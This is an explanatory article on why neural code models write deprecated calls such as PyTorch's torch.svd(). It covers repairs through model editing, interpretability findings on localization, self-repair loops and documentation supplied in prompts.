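# Fixing and Explaining the Output of Neural Code Generators

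## What it means to fix one output of a code model

A neural code generator, or *code model*, is a language model that writes code. Given the first lines of a function or a request in English, it produces code that plausibly comes next. Code models complete lines in programming editors and write whole files for software agents. Their output often works, but someone who finds a fault in it can correct the program and still have no obvious place to correct the model.

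In older code generators, a maintainer can correct an error at its source. Compilers and template-based generators, which fill the gaps in prewritten code, both apply rules that somebody wrote. If a template emits a call to a function that no longer exists, a maintainer can search for the call, find the template, change it and regenerate every affected file. This corrects every copy of the error because one rule produced them all. The builders of a code model don't write such rules. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they specify how the model learns but not what it learns. Training produces millions or billions of numbers, none of which is labelled with the name of a function.

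### How a code model produces a line

A code model works on *tokens*, which are chunks of text such as a whole word, a piece of a word, or a bracket. The vocabulary of possible tokens is fixed and typically has 50,000 to 200,000 entries (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. One entry becomes the next token, and the computation runs again on the lengthened text until the model emits a stop token or reaches a length limit. Each token, right or wrong, becomes part of the input for every later token.

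Nearly all current code models are *transformers*. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then passes it through a stack of layers. Barolo gives the usual depth as 12 to more than 100 layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part.

*Attention* carries information from one position in the text to another. It computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for that position and each earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score. Attention then normalizes the scores and outputs the sum of the values weighted by them. This is how an import statement at the top of a file can affect a call forty lines below. The *feed-forward* part handles each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result to the original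 size. These feed-forward parts hold about two thirds of a model's parameters. According to Barez and colleagues, they often transform features and retrieve facts.

Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that every position has a running total, the *residual stream*, which all layers read from and add to. Leaving out a rescaling step, the arithmetic of one layer is:

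vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the last vector equals the starting vector plus what every layer added. A final matrix converts that vector into the probabilities for the next token. The probability of a wrong token therefore depends on contributions from all the layers.

The difference between a model's weights and its activations matters for every repair. The *weights* are the learned parameters in the model's matrices, and they stay the same for every prompt. The *activations* are the values the model computes while it processes one prompt, including the residual stream. Changing a weight can affect all later prompts, whereas changing an activation affects only the current run.

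The last step is to choose a token from the probabilities. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output. *Sampling* draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature sharpens the distribution when below 1 and flattens it when above 1. Under sampling, a wrong call with a probability of 30 percent will be absent from most runs, so one good run is poor evidence of a fix. Under greedy decoding, the output depends only on which token ranks first. *Neuron Patching* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a toy model whose vocabulary is the alphabet. The wanted letter, h, ranks fourth, and the model outputs k. The method changes one neuron (a single unit in a feed-forward layer), which lifts h to second place, and continues changing neurons until h ranks first.

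### The example: a deprecated call in PyTorch

PyTorch, a widely used Python library for deep learning, can compute the *singular value decomposition* of a matrix. This splits a matrix A into three factors, A = U · diag(S) · Vᴴ, where Vᴴ is the transpose of V if the numbers are real and the conjugate transpose if they are complex. Programmers use the decomposition, for instance, to find the main axes of a cloud of points. PyTorch's older function for it, `torch.svd()`, still runs but is deprecated, which means the developers advise against using it and intend to remove it. Its replacement is `torch.linalg.svd()`.

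Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, collected prompts on which three small open code models still write deprecated calls. One prompt is the beginning of a function `svd_basis(points)`, which subtracts the centre from the points and stops just before the decomposition. The model completes it with the deprecated `torch.svd()`. They kept a prompt only if the model gave the deprecated call in all three greedy completions, which rules out a chance result.

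Once the model has written `torch.`, the old call continues with `svd` and the new one with `linalg` (the exact tokens depend on the model's vocabulary). If `svd` is even slightly more probable, greedy decoding writes the old call every time. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, measured how often models use the old function. They took 145 pairs of old and new functions from eight Python libraries and gave seven models 28,125 incomplete functions. Of the completions that used either member of a pair, 25 to 38 percent used the old one, depending on the model. For PyTorch the share was roughly 50 to 70 percent.

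They trace the errors to two conditions. Public repositories, the main source of training code, contain both the old and new versions of a call, and decoding picks the likelier tokens with no information about which version is obsolete. The surrounding code then influences which version the model writes. On prompts cut from functions that originally used the old call, the models wrote the old call in 70 to 90 percent of the relevant completions, compared with 9 to 18 percent on prompts from functions that used the new call. In many cases, then, the model can already produce both calls, and a correction has to change which one it writes in a given context.

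Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness in milder form. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, tested thirteen models on successive versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, without tools. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on functions that had not. When the researchers repeated the PyTorch tests on three models with extended reasoning, scores rose, but the gap still widened for more recent releases. An outdated call that still runs also passes static checks, so a coding agent has no reason to open the documentation.

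It might seem enough to replace one name with the other. The documentation page for PyTorch's *torch.svd* lists differences that make this unsafe. The old function returns V and the new one returns Vᴴ. The defaults are also opposite. The old function has an argument `some`, the new one an argument `full_matrices`, and both are true unless the programmer changes them, but `some=True` requests the reduced decomposition and `full_matrices=True` the full one. The documentation of PyTorch's *torch.linalg.svd* has an example with a matrix of 5 rows and 3 columns: U comes out as 5 by 5 by default, and as 5 by 3 with `full_matrices=False`. A faithful replacement for `U, S, V = torch.svd(A)` therefore takes two lines:

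```
U, S, Vh = torch.linalg.svd(A, full_matrices=False)
V = Vh.mH
```

Suppose that `points` has one row per point and three columns. V and Vᴴ are then both 3 by 3, so a program that receives one in place of the other runs without an error message. If a later line expects the first column of V, which is the main axis of the cloud, but receives Vᴴ, it reads the first coordinate of each of the three axes instead, and the result is wrong.

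The difference in defaults is usually more noticeable. In the PyTorch forum thread *Difference of implementation between torch.svd and torch.linalg.svd*, Guglielmo reported that `torch.svd` worked on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, but `torch.linalg.svd` failed because it tried to allocate too much. The matrix was a single column of 278,775,000 numbers. A full U would have as many columns as rows and take up about 310 petabytes at four bytes a number. Setting `full_matrices=False` solved the problem.

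### What "fix it" can mean

Someone who finds `torch.svd()` in `svd_basis` may only want a correct program. They can fix it with ordinary programming, by putting in the two lines, checking how the rest of the function uses V, and running the tests. This doesn't change the model, so it will write the old call again.

A team that meets the same error every week will want the model to stop making it, so the correction has to work on prompts that nobody has written yet. Gu and colleagues prefer correcting the model to extensive post-processing of generated code, arguing that it repairs the source of the fault. Lin and colleagues argue that automatically replacing a function's old name with its new one in the output does not ensure valid arguments when the function's signature or behaviour has changed. Substitution also delays the output, since a checker has to scan each completion before the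 user sees it.

The person may instead want to know why the model wrote the line, perhaps to judge whether to trust the rest of the file. An answer could point to the training data, as Wang and colleagues do, or to the computation that ranked `svd` above `linalg` on this prompt. Explaining the computation is hard, partly because the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*.

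Explaining a neural network's output often does not provide a way to repair it, as an explanation usually does in ordinary debugging. Barez and colleagues point out that even when researchers have located a mechanism and confirmed it by experiment, they do not automatically gain reliable control over the behaviour. Gu and colleagues likewise treat the neurons that cause a failure and the neurons that can solve it as different sets. A repair can also succeed without an explanation. A developer who retrains a model on newer code may get rid of `torch.svd()` without learning anything about how the old model produced it.

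### Four criteria for a correction

Lin and colleagues judge whether a correction to a model has worked using four criteria from research on *model editing*, which makes small targeted changes to a trained model or to a memory attached to it. The original model is f, the corrected model is f′, the prompt that exposed the error is x, and the desired call is y, here `torch.linalg.svd()`.

*Effectiveness* requires f′(x) = y. Given the original `svd_basis(points)` prompt, the corrected model writes the new call.

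*Generalization* requires the same result on a reworded prompt with the same meaning. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite each prompt using 14 rules that preserve behaviour, and two of the researchers checked the rewrites. In the reworded example, the function is `svd_basis(data_points)` and the subtraction is `shift_ps = data_points - centroid`. A correction that works on `points` but fails on `data_points` depends on the prompt's wording.

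*Portability* requires the fixed model to use the new call in a different program that depends on the same knowledge. One test prompt is a function named `PCA`, for principal component analysis, a standard way to reduce the number of dimensions in data. Its structure and variable names differ from those of `svd_basis`, but the original model also completes it with `torch.svd()`.

*Specificity* requires f′(u) = f(u) for every unrelated prompt u, so the corrected model should also reproduce the original model's unrelated mistakes. To make the test demanding, the researchers searched 100,000 Python files for the five snippets most similar to each corrected prompt, excluding any that contained the old call or the new one.

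A correction can do very well on one criterion and badly on another. In tests on the model Qwen2.5-Coder, an editing method that stores corrections in an attached memory produced the right function on 97.8 percent of the corrected prompts but on only 6.3 percent of the reworded ones, barely above the unedited model's 5.1 percent. A method that adjusts the attention weights had the best portability score of the ten methods tried, 71.4 percent, but kept the original function call on only 49.2 percent of the unrelated prompts.

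These percentages count a completion as right if it contains the wanted function, whatever the arguments. A stricter measure compares the whole line with the programmer's, so it would penalize omitting `full_matrices=False` if the programmer included it. Both measures cover only that line, so they can't detect that the code below it still needs V but now receives Vᴴ. For `torch.svd()`, there would still be reason to run the program even after a perfect score on all four criteria.

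### Who can change what

The available repairs depend on how much of the model one can access. Barolo distinguishes between proprietary models, whose owners choose what to disclose; open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download; and the few open-source models released with their training data, code and logs.

| Position | Can inspect | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| User of a closed model | Prompts and outputs | The prompt; the generated program |
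| Holder of open weights | Also weights and activations | Also activations during a run; the weights |
| Developer of the model | Also the training data and training history | Also the training data; the whole model, by retraining |

A user who wants a closed model to stop using `torch.svd()` can only change the prompt or correct the output. In tests by Cipollone and colleagues, naming the required library version in the prompt did not improve accuracy, but describing the wanted function without naming it raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Someone with access to a model's weights can also edit the model itself. Lin and colleagues made single edits to models of up to 3 billion parameters within seconds, on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The developer can also retrain the model on current code, but Lin and colleagues consider this too costly to repeat each time a library changes.

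Limited access also makes an output harder to explain. Someone with downloaded weights can trace the computation that led to `torch.svd()`, but usually cannot count how often the call occurred in training, because open weights seldom come with open data. Wang and colleagues could not count calls in CodeLlama's training set, which is not public, so they searched public repositories instead. They found 9,022 functions with old calls and 19,103 with new ones, and used the ratio as a proxy for the mix in the models' training data.

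## Why a wrong line has no single cause inside the model

Experiments on language models suggest that a model's knowledge of a function such as `torch.svd()` is spread across several places, that those places also store other knowledge, and that the model uses it in more than one step. Someone with access to the weights may therefore be unable to stop the model from writing `torch.svd()` by changing only the part responsible, as a maintainer changes one template. Some broad properties of code, however, do depend on small groups of neurons.

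### Concepts that share the same numbers

In superposition, each concept has a direction in the residual stream, and the directions overlap because there are more concepts than dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks and showed that a network can also compute with concepts stored this way.

A small example needs three concepts and two dimensions. Give the concepts A, B and C directions of length 1, at 120 degrees to each other:

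```
A = ( 1.0,  0.00)
B = (-0.5,  0.87)
C = (-0.5, -0.87)
```

The dot product of an activation with a concept's direction measures how strongly that concept is present. If only A is present, the activation is (1, 0). The reading is 1 for A but −0.5 for B and C, which should both be 0. A network can remove this interference by treating negative readings as zero, so the arrangement works well when the concepts rarely occur together. If A and B are both present, the reading for each is only 0.5. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is 0.

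Let A stand for "use the old PyTorch call" and B and C for two unrelated properties of a program. On a prompt where only B is on, subtracting A from the activation raises the reading of B from 1 to 1.5 and that of C from −0.5 to 0. A change to the weights has the same problem. If it adds a correction in proportion to the reading of A, it adds −0.5 times that correction when only B is on. This makes the edit less specific, even though it targeted only A. In a large model, most pairs of directions are much closer to a right angle, so each pair interferes less, but there are far more pairs.

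The example also shows why single neurons are hard to interpret. Suppose each of the two coordinates is one neuron. The first has the value 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, and the second has 0, 0.87 and −0.87. Neither neuron stands for one concept, and switching off the first would erase A and weaken the other two. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes such *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to seemingly unrelated things, as a major obstacle to analysing a model neuron by neuron. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the overlapping concepts.

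How well a network represents a concept may also depend on how often the concept occurs. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that toy models with 1,000 concepts tended to represent the more frequent ones better. Nearly every concept's vector had a length close to 1 or 0, so the network either kept the concept or dropped it. If large code models behave similarly, a function that few programs call may have no clear direction to correct.

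### Many components add to one token's score

The attention part of each layer consists of several *attention heads* that work in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how heads and feed-forward neurons contribute to a simple coding error, the wrong number of closing brackets. They gave seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, prompts such as `print(str(str(412`, which needs `)))`. The models' vocabularies have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so each prompt has only one correct next token. All seven models always closed one or two brackets correctly, but the four GPT-2 models never closed four correctly.

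The researchers measured how much each head or neuron adds to each token's score by applying the model's final matrix to that component's output alone. In CodeLlama-7b, 27 of the 1,024 heads favoured the right token at least 70 percent of the time for one of the four bracket counts. Six did so for two counts, and one for all four. That last head was right almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96 percent. So the model contained a component that could do the task, and its errors came from less reliable components that added more to the scores of wrong tokens.

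One CodeLlama neuron raises the scores of both right and wrong tokens. When a prompt needs one closing bracket, the neuron's activation is negative, which raises the score of `)`. When a prompt needs four, its activation is positive, which raises the score of `))))` but inevitably that of `)))` too. Weakening this neuron to prevent a surplus of `)))` would also weaken its support for the right answer on other prompts.

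Rai and colleagues repaired the error without removing any of its causes. They ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy on four brackets from 0 to about 100 percent. In Pythia-6.9b, two sets of four heads with no head in common each had this effect, so the set that repairs the error isn't unique. Heads involved in the task were not always helpful to amplify. When the researchers amplified ten well-chosen heads in GPT-2 Medium and then added five that matter for the task but cannot write directly to the output, accuracy fell from about 100 to 4 percent.

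The prompts were synthetic, and choosing between `svd` and `linalg` is less clear-cut than counting brackets and depends on more of the preceding text. In the line `U, S, V = torch.svd(A)`, the model has written `U, S, V =` before it reaches `torch.`, and the name `V` suits the old function's output better than the new one's. Part of the cause may therefore be a token the model itself wrote earlier in the line. Wang and colleagues found that the surrounding program also matters.

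### Code has no obvious key to look up

Much of what researchers know about editing models comes from editing facts such as "the capital of France is Paris", which has a subject (France), a relation (capital of) and an object (Paris). Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) observe in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* that most editing research centres on facts because this form gives researchers a clear unit to intervene on, a target output and established measures.

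The subject matters because some leading methods use it as a key. ROME and MEMIT, which write new associations into feed-forward weights, work on the model's internal state at the subject's last token. *Everything is Editable* (2024) tested both methods with the last token of the whole question instead. ROME's accuracy fell from 77.9 to 44.1 percent on the edited questions and from 68.4 to 23.6 percent on paraphrases. MEMIT's accuracy on the edited questions fell from 74.8 to 37.6 percent.

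In `svd_basis(points)`, it is hard to say which token is the subject. It could be `points`, the function's name, or the subtraction of the centre that makes a decomposition the natural next step. The `PCA` function from the portability test is written differently but needs the same call. Writing the correction as the triple (`torch.svd`, is replaced by, `torch.linalg.svd`) puts the key in the wrong place, because the prompt that leads to the error stops before `torch.svd` appears. An edit stored under that name might correct the model's answer to a question about the old function and still leave the completion unchanged.

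The object is also longer in code. "Paris" is one word, whereas the replacement for `torch.svd()` consists of a call, an argument and a second line that recovers V. In *AnyEdit*, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue that changing the model's state at a single token is often too weak for such targets. Code has to stay consistent across syntax, variables and sometimes several lines, and the unedited model usually gives the whole desired text a low probability. In their tests, MEMIT and a related method, AlphaEdit, performed much worse when the target exceeded 30 tokens. They instead split the target into chunks and edit the model's state at the last token of each chunk in turn, with the earlier chunks already in the input. On code, this raised a score for textual overlap with the target by about 60 percent. Overlap is a weak measure for code, since a program can match nearly every token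 and still fail to run.

In *Model Editing for LLMs4Code*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six editing methods on three code models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. Most of the methods worked far less well than they do on general language models, and all of them did worse when the model had to write code from a description than when it had to describe code. These results are consistent with the missing subject and the long object causing trouble, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

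### Finding a fact does not show where to change it

Even for simple facts, knowing where the model carries the information may not help to choose the place for an edit. ROME's designers had chosen its layer with *causal tracing*, which works by damaging the prompt and then restoring one part of the computation. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then copies the undamaged output of a few adjacent layers at one token into the damaged run and checks how much of the probability returns:

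tracing effect = p(Seattle, noise, part restored) − p(Seattle, noise)

A large effect means that the restored part carried information about the answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether it also marks a good place to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. Then they used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, at nine different layers in turn, and measured how far the edit raised the probability of the new answer:

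rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

These figures leave some doubt, because ROME scored above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the result held when Hase and colleagues repeated the test with four editing methods and five versions of the task, which gave more variation to explain. These versions included erasing a fact, reinforcing it, and forcing the right answer from a noised prompt, as tracing does. On average, the choice of layer now explained 58.5 percent of the variation, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. The researchers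 suggest that many layers can store a fact, and that some of them happen to do so. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit at one layer can override what others have contributed.

Later work mostly supports the doubts about tracing. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced one fact, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked tokens rather than write from left to right. Across layers, the tracing effect correlated strongly with editing success in one model (0.98) but weakly in the other (0.33). Tracing can therefore identify the right layers to edit, but confirming that requires running the edits.

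A successful edit is not reliable evidence of where a behaviour resides, either. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. A standard intervention on these heads made the model more truthful, and the same intervention on random heads usually did not. This difference is weak evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness, because when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location, 16 random heads often did as well as the chosen ones. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone was enough.

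Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) offer the main opposing evidence in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, but argue that this is because it measures effects on the output. It therefore tends to find the components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer and miss the earlier layers that retrieve it. To find those earlier layers, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and picked the layers where accuracy rose sharply. They then retrained only the selected parts of three models to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a wrong sport.

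Edits to the retrieval layers carried over to multiple-choice questions better than the alternatives, by more than 40 points. They were also harder to undo. The researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes, then tested them on the other half. Up to 63 percent of the supposedly forgotten answers came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 percent after edits to the retrieval layers. The advantage nearly disappeared when the task was to change the answer for every player of one sport. Still, the location of an edit seems to affect whether the correction survives new question formats and further training more than whether it works on the original prompt. Nobody has an equally simple set of labels for finding the retrieval layers for `torch.svd()`.

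There is also no way to tell beforehand, with little compute, whether a localized edit is worth trying. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared such edits with training on examples of the right behaviour, for failures of AI agents in five model families. None of the low-compute measurements it tested predicted which would do better, and the outcome could change between random seeds of the same model.

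### What does sit in a small part of a code model

A model's ability to write a particular programming language is much easier to locate. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, looked for neurons specific to C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They scored each neuron for each language by multiplying the size of its activation by the size of the loss gradient with respect to that activation, averaged over code in that language. A high score means the neuron is active and a small change in it would affect the prediction. A neuron counted as specific to a language if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other and it ranked in the top 1 percent.

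These neurons made up less than 0.7 percent of Llama and 0.5 percent of Qwen. The researchers set these neurons' activations to zero and measured Pass@3, here the percentage of programming problems for which at least one of three attempts passed all the tests.

| Model | Neurons set to zero | Pass@3 in that language | Pass@3 in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 315 for Go | 34.8 → 4.3 | Python: 46.3 → 44.5 |
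| Llama | 2,290 for C++ | 47.6 → 6.7 | Java: 49.4 → 31.7 |
| Llama | 4,656 for Python | 46.3 → 7.9 | JavaScript: 40.9 → 9.2 |
| Qwen | 9,400 for Python | 76.8 → 43.9 | JavaScript: 98.2 → 97.0 |

Switching off 315 random neurons in Llama lowered the Go score only to 32.9, so the Go neurons matter. But the separation between languages is incomplete and varies by model. Llama's Python neurons are nearly as important for JavaScript as for Python, while Qwen's are not. Another 12,000 or so Llama neurons were active across all five languages, and without them the model could not solve any problems in any of them.

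The results depend heavily on the measure used to find the neurons. An older measure, based only on how unevenly a neuron is active across languages, picked out 2,752 Python neurons in Llama. Zeroing them lowered the Python score by 8 percent and the JavaScript score by 36 percent. With the same measure, *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) found language-specific neurons for most languages in Llama 3.1, but none for Java and C#, which closely resemble other languages.

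Yin and colleagues also found *concept layers*, where activations reflect what a program does more than how it is written. They compared each layer's average activations for a function with those for the same function with renamed variables or in another programming language. The averages were most alike in layers 8–15 of Llama and 31–43 of Qwen. In the same ranges, a simple classifier was least accurate at identifying a token's grammatical role. A correction that must still work when `points` is renamed `data_points` might do better in these layers than in the early ones, which follow the surface of the text, but similar averages do not prove that it would.

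In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) looked for tokens that a model treats alike by sorting token activations from 30,000 programs into 350 clusters, mainly in the small model CodeBERT. Many clusters were easy to name, such as `public`, `private` and `protected`, or `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`. In the last layer, 328 of the 350 matched a grammatical category. But 21 had no clear role in the program, and others mixed control flow, error handling and the use of names. The method shows that a model groups the mathematical functions together, but not what makes it choose `max` over `abs` in a given line.

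The properties that localize well to specific neurons, such as the language of a file or the grammatical role of a token, apply to many tokens and appear often in training. The choice of one call over another in a particular program is narrower and depends on context, and no experiment of this kind has traced it to a small, exclusive set of neurons.

Correcting such a choice probably involves several kinds of learning at once. Ramnauth and Scassellati taught Llama-3.1-8B different kinds of material by training small added matrices in its early, middle or late layers, or in all of them. Training only the early layers was almost enough to teach a made-up word (97.2 percent, against 99.7 for all layers), but the model did 44 points worse at applying the word in new uses. For facts, the late layers were the best single region, at 52.1 percent against 89.6 for all layers. For rules of behaviour,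 training the late layers worked better for teaching the action, and training the middle layers worked better for teaching when to withhold it. The materials were synthetic and contained no library updates, but replacing `torch.svd()` also requires a new name, a fact about the library and a rule about when it applies, and these may be learned best in different layers.

For function calls, localization has so far been most useful for deciding which layers not to edit. Lin and colleagues measured how strongly each layer's weights affected the prediction of different library functions. Some layers mattered for every function, and others mainly for the one they wanted to correct. The editing method with the best portability had disturbed half of the unrelated prompts, so they kept it from changing the shared layers. Specificity rose by 79.1, 67.6 and 45.5 percent in the three models, while the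 other three criteria stayed about the same.

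## Repairing the program and leaving the model alone

Someone who finds `torch.svd()` in a generated program can correct the program, add information to the prompt, or restrict the tokens the model may choose. None of these changes the model's weights or requires knowing where the model stores `torch.svd()`.

### Returning the error to the model

The most common repair is a loop. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, ran it on seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with up to five attempts per problem:

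1. The model receives the problem and writes a program.
2. A script runs the program against the tests in an isolated process.
3. If every test passes, the loop stops. Otherwise the script records the error message.
4. The model receives the problem, its last program and the error message, and writes a new program, which goes back to step 2.

The loop helped every model. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the share solved rose by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points. On 257 problems from a similar set, MBPP, it rose by 16 to 30 points. The first two repairs produced 76 to 95 percent of the gain. Models differed widely in how many of their failures they repaired. Llama 3.1 8B eventually corrected 30 percent of the HumanEval programs it first got wrong, while Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected 73 percent.

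The models' success also depended on the kind of error. They repaired about 77 percent of errors involving an undefined name and 66 percent of syntax errors, but only 45 percent of assertion errors, where the program runs and returns a wrong result. The message for an undefined name includes the name, while a failed assertion gives little information about which line is at fault.

If a future version of PyTorch removes `torch.svd()`, the program will stop with a message that names the missing function, and the loop will probably correct it. For now the old call still runs, so tests of the result pass and the loop never reaches step 4. If the model switches to `torch.linalg.svd()` but treats Vᴴ as V, only a test that checks the direction of the main axis will fail, and models repair that kind of error least often.

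### Debugging one part at a time

The basic loop returns the whole program to the model, even if the fault is in one line. *From Code to Correctness* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents MGDebugger, which first has the model split the program into a tree of small functions, with the main function at the root. It then debugs each function, starting with the smallest. The model uses the whole program's tests to work out what the function should return for a given input. If the function fails a test derived this way, the model goes through the code line by line, predicts the value of each important variable, and rewrites the function. MGDebugger then moves up to the function that calls it.

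In one test, a program that should list the odd numbers in a Collatz sequence computed n × 2 + 1 instead of n × 3 + 1. Other debugging methods corrected the formula but lost the final 1 of the sequence. MGDebugger handled generating the sequence and picking out the odd numbers separately, and got both right. Splitting `svd_basis` the same way would give the decomposition its own tests, which could expose a transposed V before later lines use it.

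DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's accuracy on HumanEval was 76.8 percent without debugging, 82.3 percent when the model was told only that its program was wrong, and 94.5 percent with MGDebugger. MGDebugger reached 89.0 percent without splitting the program. The model's predictions of variable values were usually right (389 of the 413 that the researchers checked), and so were the tests it derived (291 of 312). But a wrong test can lead the model to change a correct function. The comparison also favours MGDebugger because it limits iterations rather than calls to the model. Every method had ten iterations, but one iteration of MGDebugger covers the entire tree and can take many calls.

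### Repairing or starting again

A second attempt can succeed merely because it is a second attempt. If each attempt passes with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k passes is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3 and k = 5, this is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. A repair method that uses five attempts therefore has to beat 83 percent, not 30 percent, to show that the error messages help.

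In practice, repeated sampling solves fewer problems than the formula predicts from an average p, because problems differ. Suppose p is 0.6 for half of the problems and 0 for the rest. The average is still 0.3, but five attempts solve only 49 percent of the problems. All the attempts come from the same weights, so a gap in the model's knowledge affects them all. Attempts in a repair loop depend on each other even more directly, since each prompt contains the previous failure.

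*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repair with fresh sampling on the models of the time, allowing each method the same number of programs. On a harder set of problems, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well with repair as with fresh sampling when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once. It did slightly worse with repair (0.97 times) when it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs of each. Having varied first programs mattered more than repeatedly repairing any one of them. GPT-4's diagnosis of the faults seemed to be the weak point. When human programmers explained the faults instead, the share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3 to 52.6 percent.

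Newer models repair better, though the advantage over fresh sampling is still small. Arimbur compared up to five attempts in a repair loop with five independent samples on HumanEval. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3 percent with repair and 90.9 percent with sampling, a difference of four problems. Qwen3 32B solved 92.7 percent with either method, and the 8B model did better with sampling (79.9 against 76.8 percent). Repair used 11 to 54 percent fewer tokens, but the loop stopped at the first success, while the sampling figures count all five programs even when the first was correct. The two methods also used different temperatures.

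Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, removed both differences in a test of small Qwen2.5-Coder models on 378 problems. After a failed first attempt, each model had up to eight retries at the same temperature, stopping at the first success. In one condition, the model received only the original problem again. In the other three, it also saw its failed program with either only a notice that it had failed, the test output, or the test output and an instruction to diagnose the fault in words first.

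| Model size | Problem only | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output | Same, with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Starting again worked best for the two smaller models and took the least compute for all three. The test output made no significant difference compared with the bare notice. Results from the 1.5-billion-parameter model also show that real attempts are far from independent. It solved 56.6 percent of the problems on the first attempt, so the formula for independent attempts predicts that it would solve over 99.9 percent after nine.

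Verma attributes the harm to *anchoring*. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33 to 68 percent of retries, compared with 2 to 14 percent for models that started again. Adding solutions to other problems did not cause this harm, so prompt length does not explain it. The harm shrank as first attempts improved, which fits the better results of larger models. Nobody has yet run the same controlled test on larger models, so how much they gain from the error message itself remains uncertain.

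### Documentation and project rules in the prompt

A prompt can also supply knowledge that the training data lacked. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven older models on 270 changes to Python libraries. Given a short description of the change, the models used the new interface in 74.6 percent of their programs, and 42.6 percent of those programs ran. Adding the function's documentation raised these figures to 92.9 and 66.4 percent. Across all programs, the share that both used the new interface and ran rose from about 34 to 58 percent.

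Functions that stayed in the library but changed their name, arguments or output caused the most trouble, and wrong arguments were a leading reason programs did not run. This suggests that `torch.linalg` is the easy part of the PyTorch correction and `full_matrices=False` is the harder part. Asking the models to reason first and then check their code against the documentation raised the share of programs that ran by a further 11 percent in relative terms.

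Documentation helps stronger models too. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 problems that each require a particular version of a library. Automatically retrieved documentation raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 48.5 to 58.5 percent. Cipollone and colleagues had found that naming the version alone did not help in their tests.

*NovelAPIBench* (2026) recommends documentation with examples that run and an explicit description of the interface. Together, these did nearly as well as much longer documentation. The description is especially important for a changed function, because an example may not reveal the change. The line `U, S, Vh = torch.linalg.svd(A, full_matrices=False)` is a correct example, but a model could easily copy it without transposing `Vh`. The system also has to find the right page, and models did worse with retrieved documentation than when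 the researchers supplied the correct entry.

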